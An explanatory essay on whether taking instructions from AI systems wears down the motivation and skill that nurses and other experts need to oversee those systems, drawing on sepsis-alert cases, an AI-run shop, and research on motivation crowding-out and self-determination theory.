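# Does following AI instructions erode the judgment experts need to oversee AI?

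## AI direction, human oversight and the argument that they conflict

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people monitor an AI system and can correct, override or stop it. Laws such as the European Union's AI Act require it for high-risk systems, and many companies promise it in their policies. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as a deliberate activity for which an organisation must appoint and train particular people, and which succeeds if it makes harms rarer or less severe. The overseers are often people who already know the work, such as a radiologist who checks the program that reads scans or a nurse who checks the program that predicts which patients will get worse.

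Many of the same people now take instructions from AI systems. Several researchers and commentators think this conflicts with oversight, because someone who spends the working day carrying out an AI's instructions may gradually lose both the wish to check them and the skill to check them well. The evidence on motivation and the evidence on skill come from different fields of research.

### Assisting, evaluating, assigning and instructing

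Phrases such as "AI assistant" and "AI boss" cover several relations between an AI system and a worker. A system can *assist*, by finding or drafting something when the worker asks. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes ChatEHR, a Stanford Medicine tool that lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's medical record. A system can *evaluate*, by scoring a worker's results or punctuality. It can *assign tasks*, as when software reorders the queue of patients in an emergency room. And it can *instruct*, by telling the worker what to do within a task, such as to draw blood from a particular patient now.

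One product may summarize information, evaluate workers, assign tasks and give instructions, so its label is little help in telling these functions apart. It is more useful to ask who must justify departing from the software's output. A doctor who ignores a summary from ChatEHR doesn't have to explain why. Workers evaluated by software are accountable for the result but still choose the method, and workers who are assigned tasks by software usually choose the method too. Instructions cover the method itself, and anyone who departs from them has to give a reason.

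AI advice and AI direction differ in whether a person has to justify following the system. Under AI advice, the system offers a view or a draft, and the person forms a judgment and decides. If the advice was bad, the person has to explain why they took it. Under AI direction, the system tells the person what to do next, and the employer expects them to comply unless there is a reason not to, so they don't have to justify obeying.

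### The sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection. Early treatment is critical, so many hospitals run software that watches patient records for signs of it and alerts staff. Hospitals differ in what they require the nurse to do after an alert. *Does AI-Driven Tool Improve Evidence-Based Care and Reduce Sepsis Mortality?* reports that the University of California San Diego sends the alert to the emergency nurse because nurses often have the most contact with patients. The nurse judges whether the physician needs to hear of it at once, so the alert serves as AI advice. Northern Light Health's *Cerner IP RN SIRS Sepsis* (2025), a hospital system's instruction sheet for a simpler alert triggered by a fixed combination of recorded signs, gives the nurse less discretion. The nurse must notify the provider and document the call, but the provider still decides on treatment.

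Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* summarises a Wall Street Journal report about Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento. An alert flagged one of her patients as septic, but Beebe was sure it was wrong because the algorithm had not accounted for his leukaemia. She said that hospital rules required her to follow the sepsis protocol unless a physician approved an override, and that she could face discipline if she turned out to be wrong. "I can't know why," she told the Journal. "I just have to do it." She drew the patient's blood, and the test was negative. The draw added to his costs and could have exposed him to infection.

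Beebe could have faced a disciplinary hearing for ignoring a true alert, whereas complying with a false one caused her only the distress she described.

The medical center gave another account. It told the Journal that blood draws after an alert are recommended but not required, and that nurses face no discipline for an override unless it is blatantly against standards of care. Both accounts could be accurate. A nurse at the bedside cannot know in advance whether a wrong guess will count as blatant, and if she believes that she needs permission, the alert works as direction whatever the policy calls it. (Beebe is also a union representative and has pressed the hospital over other monitoring devices, so neither side is a neutral witness.)

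National Nurses United, a union, asked 1,042 registered nurses about such conflicts. About 24 percent said that AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interest. Of those roughly 250 nurses, 17 percent could override the algorithm, 31 percent could not, and 34 percent needed permission from a physician or supervisor. These figures are a poor guide to how common each rule is, because they come from a union's survey and cover only nurses who already had a complaint. They do suggest that what Beebe described was not limited to one ward.

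Scientific American reports a second case, at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. A sepsis alert appeared for an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The charge nurse, who was directing the other nurses, told Adam Hart to start intravenous fluids. Hart, a nurse helping out in the emergency department, saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. He warned that so much fluid could collect in her lungs because her kidneys were not keeping up. The charge nurse pointed to the alert and repeated the instruction, but Hart refused. A physician overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, which raised the woman's blood pressure without adding fluid.

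The program raised a flag, a protocol turned the flag into an order, and a colleague passed the order on to Hart. By then, a clinical objection looked like defiance. The hospital would not discuss the case and said that AI "supports, not supersedes" the judgment of its staff. Hospitals usually take this position. These cases therefore matter for oversight, because the nurse who receives the instruction is also the person the hospital trusts to notice when it is wrong.

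### Andon Market

The best-known example of an AI managing people in 2026 lacks that feature. Andon Labs, an AI safety startup, leased premises in San Francisco for three years and gave an AI agent called Luna the task of running a shop there, Andon Market, at a profit. Luna had a budget of $100,000, a company card and internet access. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. It picked the stock, set prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. Fortune (2026) reported that the shop had two full-time workers, whom Andon Labs formally employs with guaranteed pay and full legal protections.

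In August 2026 one worker lost their job after arriving late for 17 of 23 shifts. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) presented the episode as an early look at life under an AI boss. In Stan's less dramatic account, Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it, though it did issue warnings and arrange extra training. People at Andon Labs eventually asked it to look up its rules and judge whether the worker still suited the job. Only after this did Luna recommend dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The experiment has continued. A photograph with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, from December 2026, shows a tablet in the shop that names Claude Fable 5.2 as Luna's model.

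Luna evaluated its staff and influenced their jobs, but the staff were not experts in the sense that matters for oversight. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) found attendants greeting customers and restocking shelves, and the set-up did not rely on their trained judgment to catch Luna's mistakes. Lab employees who did not report to Luna caught one mistake, the neglected attendance policy. The shop is a clear example of AI management, but it is weak evidence about how following AI instructions affects nurses.

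### What effective oversight requires

A person can be appointed to oversee an AI system and still be unable to prevent harm. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) assume that the purpose of oversight is to mitigate risk, and conclude that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions hold.

- *Causal power*: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button fails this test, and so does an objection that the organisation ignores by default. Beebe, on her own account, could not cancel the blood draw without a physician.
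- *Epistemic access*: the person knows enough about the situation, including what the risk is and which action would avert it. Hart had this once he saw the catheter.
- *Self-control*: the person can decide on a course of action and follow through. This takes attention, so a job dull enough to make any normal person's mind wander fails the test.
- *Fitting intentions*: the person wants to mitigate the risk, while giving other people's interests their due. Someone who cannot be bothered does not meet this condition, nor does someone with a conflicting interest.

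All of this comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting. On the same account, people are morally responsible for an outcome when they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control together. So if a nurse sees harm coming but the rules bar her from acting, she is not responsible for that harm, whatever her job description. Gaube and colleagues warn that arrangements like this create an illusion of control, because they make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

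Sterz and colleagues considered making skill, or competence, a separate condition but decided against it, because being competent at a task roughly means knowing what to do and being able to do it, which the four conditions already cover. They also describe what helps or hinders each condition, and motivation and skill have different effects. Motivation starts and sustains fitting intentions and self-control, and it keeps a person working to stay informed. Domain expertise mainly improves epistemic access. For example, a physician who knows a disease well can better tell when a system has misdiagnosed it. Expertise sometimes adds causal power too. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which applies the four conditions to the design of oversight jobs, similarly links motivating, satisfying work to fitting intentions and links knowledge of the system to epistemic access.

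Motivation and expertise both contribute to epistemic access, but in different ways. A nurse needs motivation to examine the patient before starting the fluids, and expertise to understand what a catheter below the collarbone means. *Oversight judgment* requires both because it combines the ability to tell that an AI's instruction or output is wrong with the willingness to look and to act.

Beebe doubted the sepsis alert, knew enough to doubt it, and complied anyway. If her description of the rules is right, she lacked causal power. Sterz and colleagues note that people who know they must file a report after every override may leave a bad output alone if they think they can't give a good explanation. Penalties and paperwork can therefore keep a motivated, skilled overseer from overriding the AI. According to the erosion argument, years of working this way also change the overseer, so that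 lifting the penalty would no longer restore their judgment.

### The argument in five premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows. Each premise comes with the kind of finding that would refute it.

1. *AI direction removes discretion.* Discretion is the range of choices a worker may make without permission or penalty. A nurse who needs a physician's approval to depart from an alert has less of it. The premise fails if people can depart from AI instructions as freely and as cheaply as they could from whatever guided them before.
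2. *Losing discretion lowers intrinsic motivation*, which is the willingness to do a task because it is interesting or satisfying in itself. Workers who lose discretion and remain just as willing would refute this.
3. *Following instructions displaces the practice that keeps tacit skill.* Tacit skill is know-how that a person can use but cannot fully put into words, such as a nurse's sense that a patient looks wrong. The premise fails if experts follow AI instructions for a long time and their unaided performance, meaning how well they do the task when the AI is absent, does not fall.
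4. *Catching AI errors takes both motivation and skill.* People who lack one of the two and still catch as many errors as people who have both would refute this.
5. *Nothing else makes up the loss.* The premise fails if some substitute, such as refresher training or a second checker, brings the catching of errors back to its earlier level.

If all five are true, an organisation that directs its experts by AI wears down the oversight judgment on which it relies.

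Following AI direction could weaken oversight by reducing experts' motivation or their skill. The loss of motivation depends on experts losing discretion, but the loss of skill can happen without it. A nurse who is free to override an alert but never thinks about whether to do so also stops practising that judgment. Since catching errors takes both motivation and skill, losing either would be enough to weaken oversight. A critic therefore has to show that AI direction causes neither loss, that something compensates, or that catching errors doesn't require both. If skill alone were enough, a loss of motivation would harm the workers but not oversight.

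Two of the premises are easy to overstate. Hospitals ran on protocols and orders from superiors long before they had AI, so a nurse who takes instructions from a program instead of a supervisor may have lost no discretion. A person under AI direction also still does much of the work by hand. A nurse who draws blood after an alert stays in practice at drawing blood but gets less practice at deciding which patients look septic, so the third premise has to be about that second skill.

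Several authors now defend parts of the argument, though mostly for people who review an AI's work rather than people who take its instructions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) state it most forcefully in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They write about AI agents, programs that carry out many steps with little human involvement and pause to ask for approval. They argue that the person in charge approves one request after another, stops reading them closely, and over time loses the critical skills the job requires. They summarize this as "Oversight degrades the overseer." They draw on the "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, in which more capable automation leaves its operators less prepared to step in. They also suggest that training may reinforce the effects of poor oversight, creating a feedback loop.

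The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* concentrates on skill. Its author, whose views the Forum does not adopt as its own, argues that people stay competent only through practice, and that AI systems now do the work that provided it. The article names three forces. The first is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid's wrong advice and to miss problems it does not flag. The second is a cycle of deskilling, or loss of skill. For example, a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them may lose the feel for a strategic omission. The third is a limit of legal rules, which can guarantee that a person is able to intervene but not that the person can still tell when to do so. The author concludes that a better AI can weaken oversight, because people hand it more of the work. Autor and Manyika (2025), in *A Better Way to Think About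 AI*, reach a similar view from economics and technology. They write that human expertise "has a limited shelf life", and that wherever experts are the last fail-safe, someone has to make sure they keep their expertise.

Fewer people make the motivational half of the argument. In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, the behavioural scientist Michael Hallsworth argues that people stay motivated even in dull work if they feel some control over outcomes, and that losing that feeling weakens their motivation and sense of responsibility. He complains that the AI Act does not address whether overseers will have the skill, attention or motivation for the task. He also argues that earlier changes in technology may be a poor guide, because the handloom weaver who ended up watching a power loom could still recognise good cloth, whereas generative AI takes over the judging itself.

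Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* presents a different argument about motivation, from the business scholars Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. They argue that as AI errors become rare, it becomes harder to reward people for checking outputs, and the pay needed to keep them vigilant rises sharply. This can happen without any change in people's character or interest in the work. The argument bears on the fifth premise because money is an obvious way to make up for lost motivation, and Bastani and Cachon expect that to become more expensive.

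Most of these authors hold the fifth premise only as a description of current practice. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in points of friction, and employers to rotate staff and preserve their skills. The Forum's article calls for regular practice without the AI, and for rules that require people to demonstrate that they can override it. Hallsworth suggests limiting how many systems one person supervises. They probably would not propose these remedies if they thought the loss was beyond repair. They all claim that oversight erodes unless someone works to maintain it, which is a weaker claim than that AI direction must destroy it.

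## How control can reduce the will to work

Employers control workers to get more or better work from them, and they often succeed. But control, like payment, can also make workers care less about the job, and this loss of motivation offsets some or all of the gain. Economists and psychologists have found cases of this effect, called *motivation crowding-out*. If experts lose intrinsic motivation when AI direction takes away their discretion, crowding-out is the most likely mechanism.

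Effort can also fall after a new rule for other reasons. A tired nurse does less under any rule and recovers with rest. A nurse who thinks her pay is too low should respond to a raise even if the rule stays. A shirker does as little as possible from the start and does more under control. Crowding-out, by contrast, lowers the effort of people who worked well without control, and their effort may stay low after the control ends. It can occur only if people had some motivation to begin with, since, as Frey and Jegen (2000) point out in *Motivation Crowding Theory*, people can't lose interest in a task that always bored them.

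Research on this idea began with studies of payment. *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2003) describes a classic experiment in which the psychologist Edward Deci paid some students to work on an interesting puzzle and gave others the same puzzle without pay. In a later free period, the unpaid students played with it significantly more than the paid students did. The economist Bruno Frey extended the idea to commands and to regulations backed by penalties, which makes it relevant to people who follow AI instructions.

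Researchers have argued for decades about how much the effect matters. In the 1990s Judy Cameron and colleagues pooled the psychological experiments and concluded that the effect was "largely a myth". Deci, Koestner and Ryan answered in 1999 with an analysis of 68 experiments, in which tangible rewards did reduce interest in interesting tasks. They objected that Cameron's group had left out almost a fifth of the relevant studies and included boring tasks. Frey and Jegen side with Deci, but they also quote the economist Canice Prendergast, who found little conclusive evidence from workplaces. A later survey, *Theory and evidence in psychology and economics about motivation crowding out*, still describes the effect as controversial in both fields. Most of the psychological experiments tested rewards, so they are only indirect evidence about instructions.

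### Frey's formula

Frey and Jegen describe a *principal*, who wants work done, and an *agent*, who does it. The agent weighs the benefits of performing against the costs and picks the level with the largest surplus. The symbols are these:

- P is the agent's performance, and P* is the level the agent chooses.
- E is the external intervention, meaning the amount of reward, command or control.
- B is the agent's benefit from performing, including any satisfaction in the work, and C is the agent's cost, such as effort. Both depend on P and E.
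- B_P and C_P are the benefit and the cost of a little more performance.
- B_PP and C_PP are the changes in B_P and C_P as performance rises. B_PP is negative because each further bit of work brings less benefit, and C_PP is positive because each further bit costs more.
- B_PE and C_PE are the changes in B_P and C_P as control rises.

The agent stops where a little more work would cost as much as it brings, so B_P = C_P. Differentiating both sides with respect to E and rearranging gives the effect of more control on performance:

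dP*/dE = (B_PE − C_PE) / (C_PP − B_PP)

The denominator is always positive, so the sign depends on the numerator. Control increases the penalty for slacking off, which in effect makes work less of a burden, so C_PE is negative and −C_PE, the disciplining term, raises performance. B_PE, the crowding term, is negative if control takes some of the satisfaction out of the work.

Suppose a nurse closely reads P patient charts in a shift. P is six until the hospital introduces an audit, which raises E from 0 to 1. Let C_PP be 1 and B_PP be −1, so the denominator is 2. If the audit lowers the cost of reading one more chart by 2 and the benefit by 1, the effect is (−1 + 2)/2 = 0.5, and she reads 6.5 charts on average. If it lowers the cost by 1 and the benefit by 3, the effect is (−3 + 1)/2 = −1, and she reads five.

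Frey and Jegen also consider the case in which control has no disciplining effect (C_PE = 0), so any crowding-out lowers performance. Much oversight work probably comes close to this case. A hospital can easily record whether a nurse drew blood after a sepsis alert, but it can hardly record how carefully she considered whether the alert was right. A penalty for skipping the blood draw gives her a reason to draw blood, but how carefully she judges the alert still depends on her own motivation.

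The crowding term can also be positive. Frey and Jegen expect people to lose motivation if they see an intervention as controlling, and to gain motivation if they see it as supportive. They give the example of a patient who kept forgetting her blood pressure pills no matter how often her doctor admonished her. A new doctor asked her what time of day would suit her best, and she began to take them.

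### What workers infer from control

Frey's formula includes a crowding term but doesn't explain where it comes from. Bénabou and Tirole derive one from a model in which the principal knows something the agent does not, such as how unpleasant a task is or how able the agent is. The principal chooses a policy, such as a bonus, surveillance or delegation, and the agent tries to infer from that choice what the principal knows.

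In the simplest version, a manager knows how much effort a task will cost, and the worker has only a rough impression. A manager who knows that the task is hard fears that the worker has heard as much and will refuse, so she offers a larger bonus. Workers understand this, and so a large bonus is bad news about the task. The worker accepts if

θ(V + b) ≥ ĉ

where θ is the chance of success, V is what success is worth to the worker, b is the bonus for success, and ĉ is the worker's estimate of the cost after seeing the bonus. Say that θ is 0.8, V is 10 and the worker puts the cost at 7. Without a bonus, the task is worth 8 to the worker, who accepts. A bonus of 5 raises its value to 12 but might also raise the worker's estimate of the cost to 11. The worker still accepts. If the manager later withdraws the bonus, the task is worth 8 again, the estimate stays at 11, and the worker refuses. Bénabou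 and Tirole conclude that rewards work weakly in the short run and can backfire in the long run.

The same reasoning applies to control. If employers gain more from giving freedom to able workers than to weak ones, they will delegate to the people they think highly of. A worker who is given discretion can then infer that the employer has a good opinion of them, and a worker who loses it can infer the opposite. In this model, threats deter shirking only when workers expect to be caught, but they can discourage workers even when shirking would go undetected.

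This kind of crowding-out requires that the principal know something relevant that the agent does not, and be more inclined to use the incentive when the agent is weak or the task unattractive. Bénabou and Tirole think the first condition is more likely to hold in education, health or a new occupation than in a fairly standardised job. An experienced oncology nurse probably knows her own ability better than the manager who bought the sepsis software does, so she has little reason to revise her opinion of it. She may still conclude that the hospital thinks poorly of her judgment, and resent that.

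### The experiment on hidden costs

Kosfeld and Falk (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested whether people respond to control in this way. An agent starts with 120 points and a principal with none. The agent chooses how many points to give up, and the principal receives twice that number. Before the agent chooses, the principal may impose a minimum. A purely selfish agent would give nothing without a minimum and exactly the minimum with one, so in standard economic theory the principal can only gain by imposing it.

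Most agents gave less when the principal imposed the minimum. When asked, most of those who had reacted badly said they took the decision as a sign of distrust. Raising the minimum did not consistently raise or lower the principal's earnings, and an invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose that six of ten agents would freely give 20 points and the other four nothing. The average gift is 12, which is doubled to give the principal 24. If everyone gives exactly the minimum once it is imposed, the principal earns 10 with a minimum of 5, 20 with a minimum of 10, and 40 with a minimum of 20. Only the highest minimum earns more than no control. The lowest is the worst choice here because it offends the generous agents and gets little from the selfish ones.

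Later experiments found weaker effects, or effects that depend on the setting. *Performance consequences of automated workplace control* (Dorner and Fellner-Röhling, 2025) reviews several of them. Anthony Ziegelmeyer and colleagues found in 2012 that the loss of effort does not always cancel the benefit of control. Ziegelmeyer and Katrin Schmelz found that fewer people reduce their effort online than in a laboratory. In a study by Wendelin Schnedler and Radovan Vadovic, the hidden cost disappeared when agents saw the control as legitimate. Gerhard Riener and Simon Wiederhold, however, found that even weak monitoring reduced effort when the people involved had social ties. Agents in the original experiment only chose a number. When Agne Kajackaite and Peter Werner gave people real work, a minimum requirement made no significant difference to average output.

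These results suggest that the effect of control will differ between hospital wards. Nurses may lose no motivation under a sepsis protocol if they see it as a sensible defence against a deadly illness. But control seems to be more hurtful between people who know each other, as nurses and their managers do, than between strangers on the internet.

Evidence from ordinary workplaces is scarcer. *Is This Really Kneaded?* reports a field experiment in a large German bakery chain, where many workers disliked the checklists their employer used to monitor them. In a randomly chosen half of its stores, the firm removed two checklists that staff had rated as especially time-consuming and of little value. Sales rose, far fewer store managers quit, and measurable workplace problems did not increase. All of the benefit came from stores where regional managers had predicted it, so people who knew the stores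 could tell where the control was doing harm. The experiment can't isolate the effect of motivation, though, because removing the checklists also gave staff more time to sell.

### Control and difficult work

Herz and Zihlmann (2025), in *Adverse effects of control*, examined which workers perform worse under control, and on which tasks. They hired 693 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where employers pay for short online jobs, without telling them they were in a study. Each worker received 20 pictures from lacrosse matches, two of which were too blurry to read. For each picture, the worker had to say whether it was readable and, if so, enter five pieces of information about it. The instructions promised everyone a flat dollar for the set, whatever the quality of the work.

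The workers then got a second set of 20 pictures. Half worked on the same terms as before. The others learned that a computer would count the pictures they declared unreadable and that they would earn nothing if there were more than eight. Herz and Zihlmann made this limit easy to evade, because a lazy worker could declare every picture readable and type nonsense. They wanted the limit to discipline workers as little as possible, so that any crowding-out would be visible.

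Workers under the limit got 5.5 percent fewer pictures right than they would have without it, a loss of about 0.7 pictures each. They skipped fewer readable pictures, as the limit was meant to ensure, but made errors on 16.8 percent more pictures. Some of the extra errors must have been on pictures that workers would otherwise have skipped, but most can't have been, because skipping fell by only about 0.3 pictures per worker while errors rose by about one. An employer who looked only at skipped pictures would have thought the limit was working.

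The loss varied by picture. Herz and Zihlmann sorted the 18 readable pictures into thirds, once by how often uncontrolled workers got them right and once by how long those workers took.

| Pictures | Change in correct answers, sorted by difficulty | Change in correct answers, sorted by time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | no significant change | −3.0% (borderline significant) |
| Middle third | −8.3% | −7.2% |
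| Highest third | −20.5% | −12.7% |

Workers under the limit gave about 0.3 fewer correct answers on the middle third of the pictures and 0.26 fewer on the hardest third. The percentage drop is larger for the hardest pictures, at 20.5 percent, because few people got those right in the first place. The results are good evidence that control hurt performance on all but the easiest pictures, and weaker evidence that the harm keeps growing with difficulty.

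The loss also varied across workers. Herz and Zihlmann used the time people spent on the first set as a measure of non-monetary motivation, since lingering over a flat-rate job meant giving up the chance to earn money elsewhere. The limit reduced correct answers by 8.7 percent among the more motivated half and made no significant difference among the rest. Two other measures gave similar but weaker evidence. People who had reread the instructions lost 9.6 percent, against 4.2 percent for those who had not. People who played or regularly watched lacrosse lost 8.9 percent, against 4.7 percent for others, though this difference was not statistically significant. The limit also reduced the numbers of both very poor and very good performers, which made the workforce more uniform.

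This pattern matters for experts because employers need them most for difficult cases. Many nurses could start fluids after a sepsis alert, but Adam Hart was useful in Henderson because he looked more closely and saw a catheter. If control mainly reduces effort on demanding cases, and mainly among people who had been making that effort unasked, it removes the part of the work that oversight depends on. Average performance could then look almost unchanged. Herz and Zihlmann make a similar point about firms, where a small average loss can hide a large one if the hardest tasks are worth the most.

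Hospital work differs from the lacrosse picture task, however. The workers spent about seven minutes on each set, and nobody was harmed if they got one wrong. A nurse has a patient in front of her, which gives her a reason to look that a new rule doesn't remove. Herz and Zihlmann expect moderately effective controls to improve performance overall in many settings. They also warn that their result concerns control that an employer introduces into an existing relationship, which workers may take as a sign of distrust. They say it may not apply to people who join a firm where the control is already in place. A nurse who trained with sepsis alerts from her first day, for example, may not see them as a sign of distrust.

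### Whether software can signal distrust

These theories are hard to apply to AI direction. If people work less because control shows them that someone distrusts them, the effect should be weaker with a sepsis program, which has no opinion of the nurse. The program applies the same rule to every nurse on the ward, so Melissa Beebe could learn nothing about her standing from the alert. Frey and Jegen also describe a cause that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion: people may lose motivation simply because they feel that they no longer determine what they do. Research on self-determination theory deals with that feeling directly.

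Dorner and Fellner-Röhling compared control by a person with control by software. In their online experiment, 244 agents, nearly all of them students, used a mouse to place sliders at the midpoint of a line. Each correct slider earned points for both the agent and the principal. In each of five rounds, either the principal or an algorithm decided whether the agent had to reach a minimum number of correct sliders to earn anything. Participants did not know that the algorithm chose at random.

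Control by a human principal raised output, contrary to the researchers' expectations, while control by the algorithm left it unchanged. But at the end of the experiment, agents with a human principal reported lower motivation when controlled (3.39 on a five-point scale) than when not (4.01). With the algorithm, the ratings were almost the same, at 3.81 and 3.83. The output results are fragile, because the difference between the two kinds of control was only borderline statistically significant and none of the effects appeared in the first round alone. The motivation ratings fit the idea that control discourages people when they see a person's judgment behind it.

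Defenders of the crowding-out argument can reply that people are also responsible for control imposed through software. Someone at the hospital bought the sepsis program and decided that nurses would need a physician's approval to depart from it, and nurses may resent that decision as much as a supervisor's order. One result from Dorner and Fellner-Röhling gives this some support. After the slider task, each agent could send points to the principal in the hope of getting some back. Agents who had been controlled were less likely to send any, and there was no clear difference between control imposed by the principal and control imposed by the algorithm. Agents may therefore have blamed the principal for a choice the algorithm had made.

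*The impact of process automation on performance* (Strobel, 2025) tested the reply more directly. In the experiment, 254 workers chose how many points to transfer to a manager and could earn a bonus if they transferred enough. Under the ordinary process, the manager saw the transfer before setting the bonus threshold, but under the automated process, the manager had to set it in advance, as someone configuring software must. In one version of the experiment the manager chose the process, and in the other a random draw decided.

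Workers transferred less under the automated process. If they had been reacting to a message from the manager, the drop should have been larger when the manager had chosen automation, but it made no difference who chose. That counts against the reply, though not decisively, because fixing a bonus threshold early is a mild form of control, and a manager who does it may seem rigid without seeming distrustful. The workers also rated the two processes as equally fair and trustworthy but expected different thresholds, which may be why they transferred less.

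A better test would use experts in their normal jobs and give them all the same instructions. Some would receive them from a supervisor, some from software the employer had installed for everyone, some from software it had installed only for staff it rated poorly, and some from software a regulator required in every hospital. The researchers would measure how carefully each group handled difficult cases that nobody was monitoring, both while the instructions were in force and after they ended. If people react to the employer's opinion of them, effort should fall most among those the employer singled out and hardly at all where a regulator made the choice. If effort falls by the same amount in every group, the loss of choice is enough to cause it, and hospital managers could not prevent it by expressing trust in their nurses.

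## Autonomy and competence, and why some instructions do not demotivate

Surgeons follow checklists and musicians follow scores, yet few seem to lose interest in their work because of it. The psychologists Edward Deci, who ran the puzzle experiment, and Richard Ryan offer an explanation in their *self-determination theory*. They argue that people can follow instructions and stay motivated as long as they endorse what they are doing.

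### Three needs

In *Self-Determination Theory and the Facilitation of Intrinsic Motivation, Social Development, and Well-Being* (2000), Ryan and Deci argue that everyone has three basic psychological needs. *Competence* is the need to feel effective, *relatedness* the need to feel connected to other people, and *autonomy* the need to feel that one's actions are one's own. Ryan and Deci compare these needs to food and water, because plenty of one does not make up for a lack of another.

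Autonomy is different from independence. Ryan and Deci define it as "the feeling of volition that can accompany any act", including acts that depend on other people. Bradshaw and Ryan's *Autonomy Deeply Considered* also separates it from freedom and individualism. A person can therefore follow an order autonomously, or lack autonomy when nobody is giving orders. Deci and Ryan's *The Support of Autonomy and the Control of Behavior* (1987) describes a person with anorexia who refuses food intentionally but under compulsion. It also describes a patient who takes a therapist's suggestion out of deference, and who isn't acting autonomously until they grasp the suggestion as their own solution.

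Discretion differs from autonomy because it depends on the rules, not on how a person experiences them. By her own account, Melissa Beebe had neither when she followed a sepsis alert that she thought was wrong. A colleague who agreed with the alert would have had just as little discretion but more autonomy. The second premise of the erosion argument, that losing discretion lowers intrinsic motivation, therefore needs a qualification. If Ryan and Deci are right, losing discretion lowers intrinsic motivation when it also thwarts one of the three needs.

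### Motivation for dull tasks

Much of a nurse's work isn't interesting in itself, so nurses need something other than intrinsic motivation to keep doing it. Ryan and Deci arrange people's reasons for acting on a scale from least to most autonomous. The examples in the last column are about a hypothetical nurse who re-examines a patient after an alert.

| Type of motivation | Why the person acts | The nurse's reason |
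|---|---|---|
| Amotivation | No real intention | She is going through the motions |
| External regulation | Reward or punishment | Someone may audit the chart |
| Introjected regulation | Guilt, anxiety or pride | She would be ashamed to miss something |
| Identified regulation | The person values the goal | She believes that checking prevents harm |
| Integrated regulation | The goal fits the person's other values | Careful checking is part of the nurse she wants to be |
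| Intrinsic motivation | Interest or enjoyment | She finds the diagnosis absorbing |

People *internalize* a rule when they come to accept its purpose as their own. In a study of schoolchildren, Ryan and a colleague found that pupils who worked mainly because of outside pressure showed less interest and effort and tended to blame others, such as the teacher, when things went wrong. Pupils driven by guilt or pride tried harder but were more anxious and coped worse with failure. Those who valued the work also tried harder, and they enjoyed school more. If nurses resemble these pupils, a nurse who checks alerts only because of an audit may blame the software for a wrong alert and not see catching it as her job.

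How a rule is introduced can affect whether people internalize it. Ryan and Deci describe a laboratory experiment in which people internalized a dull task more fully when they heard a meaningful reason for it and the setting supported their autonomy and sense of connection to others. In controlling settings they internalized it less, and when they did, it was mostly out of guilt or pride.

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies, on motivation at work. Intrinsic motivation best predicted well-being and engagement, but identified regulation, which means doing something because one believes it matters, best predicted performance and helpful behaviour beyond the formal job. Re-reading a chart that nobody will audit is close to that kind of behaviour. AI direction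 could therefore reduce nurses' enjoyment of their work without weakening oversight, so long as they still believed in checking.

### Control and information

Within the larger theory, *cognitive evaluation theory* deals with what raises or lowers intrinsic motivation. According to Deci and Ryan, an event such as a deadline or a compliment lowers people's interest if they feel pressured by it to behave in a certain way, because they then feel that the cause of their behaviour lies outside them. It raises their interest if they take it as a sign that they are doing well and feel autonomous at the time. The same event can therefore have opposite effects on two people who interpret it differently.

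Deci and Ryan review experiments on several such events. Surveillance by video camera lowered children's interest in one experiment and college students' interest in another. Students who chose which puzzles to solve, and how long to spend on each, were more interested afterwards than students without that choice. Ryan and Deci also list threats, imposed goals and directives among the things that lower intrinsic motivation. The theory therefore covers direction by AI, but, as with crowding-out, only for tasks that people already found interesting.

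The most direct evidence that the way an event is presented affects motivation comes from studies of praise. *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 2001) compared the results of five experiments. Praise given as information about people's performance raised their intrinsic motivation, while praise that pressed them to keep performing well lowered it.

### The dispute over rewards

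That comparison supplemented a much larger meta-analysis of rewards, which Deci and colleagues published in 1999. The published version covers 128 experiments, though Frey and Jegen give the number as 68. Most of the experiments measured motivation by how long people kept working on the task in a free period, as Deci's puzzle experiment did.

Deci and colleagues report the results as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of −0.36 means that the average person who expected a reward persisted for less time than about 64 percent of those who got none.

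| What people received | Effect on free-time persistence (*d*) | Number of experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Informational praise | +0.66 | 5, shared with the next row |
| Controlling praise | −0.44 | 5, shared with the previous row |
| Unexpected tangible reward | +0.01 (not significant) | 9 |
| Expected tangible reward | −0.36 | 92 |
| Reward based on performance, with some people getting less than the maximum | −0.88 | 6 |

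In the six experiments behind the largest effect, people who got a small reward could tell from it that they had done badly, whereas the comparison groups got no feedback. In three other experiments, both groups got the same negative feedback, and the reward made no significant difference. Much of the damage may therefore come from people feeling less competent. People's stated interest also fell much less than their behaviour did, with a *d* of only −0.07 for tangible rewards.

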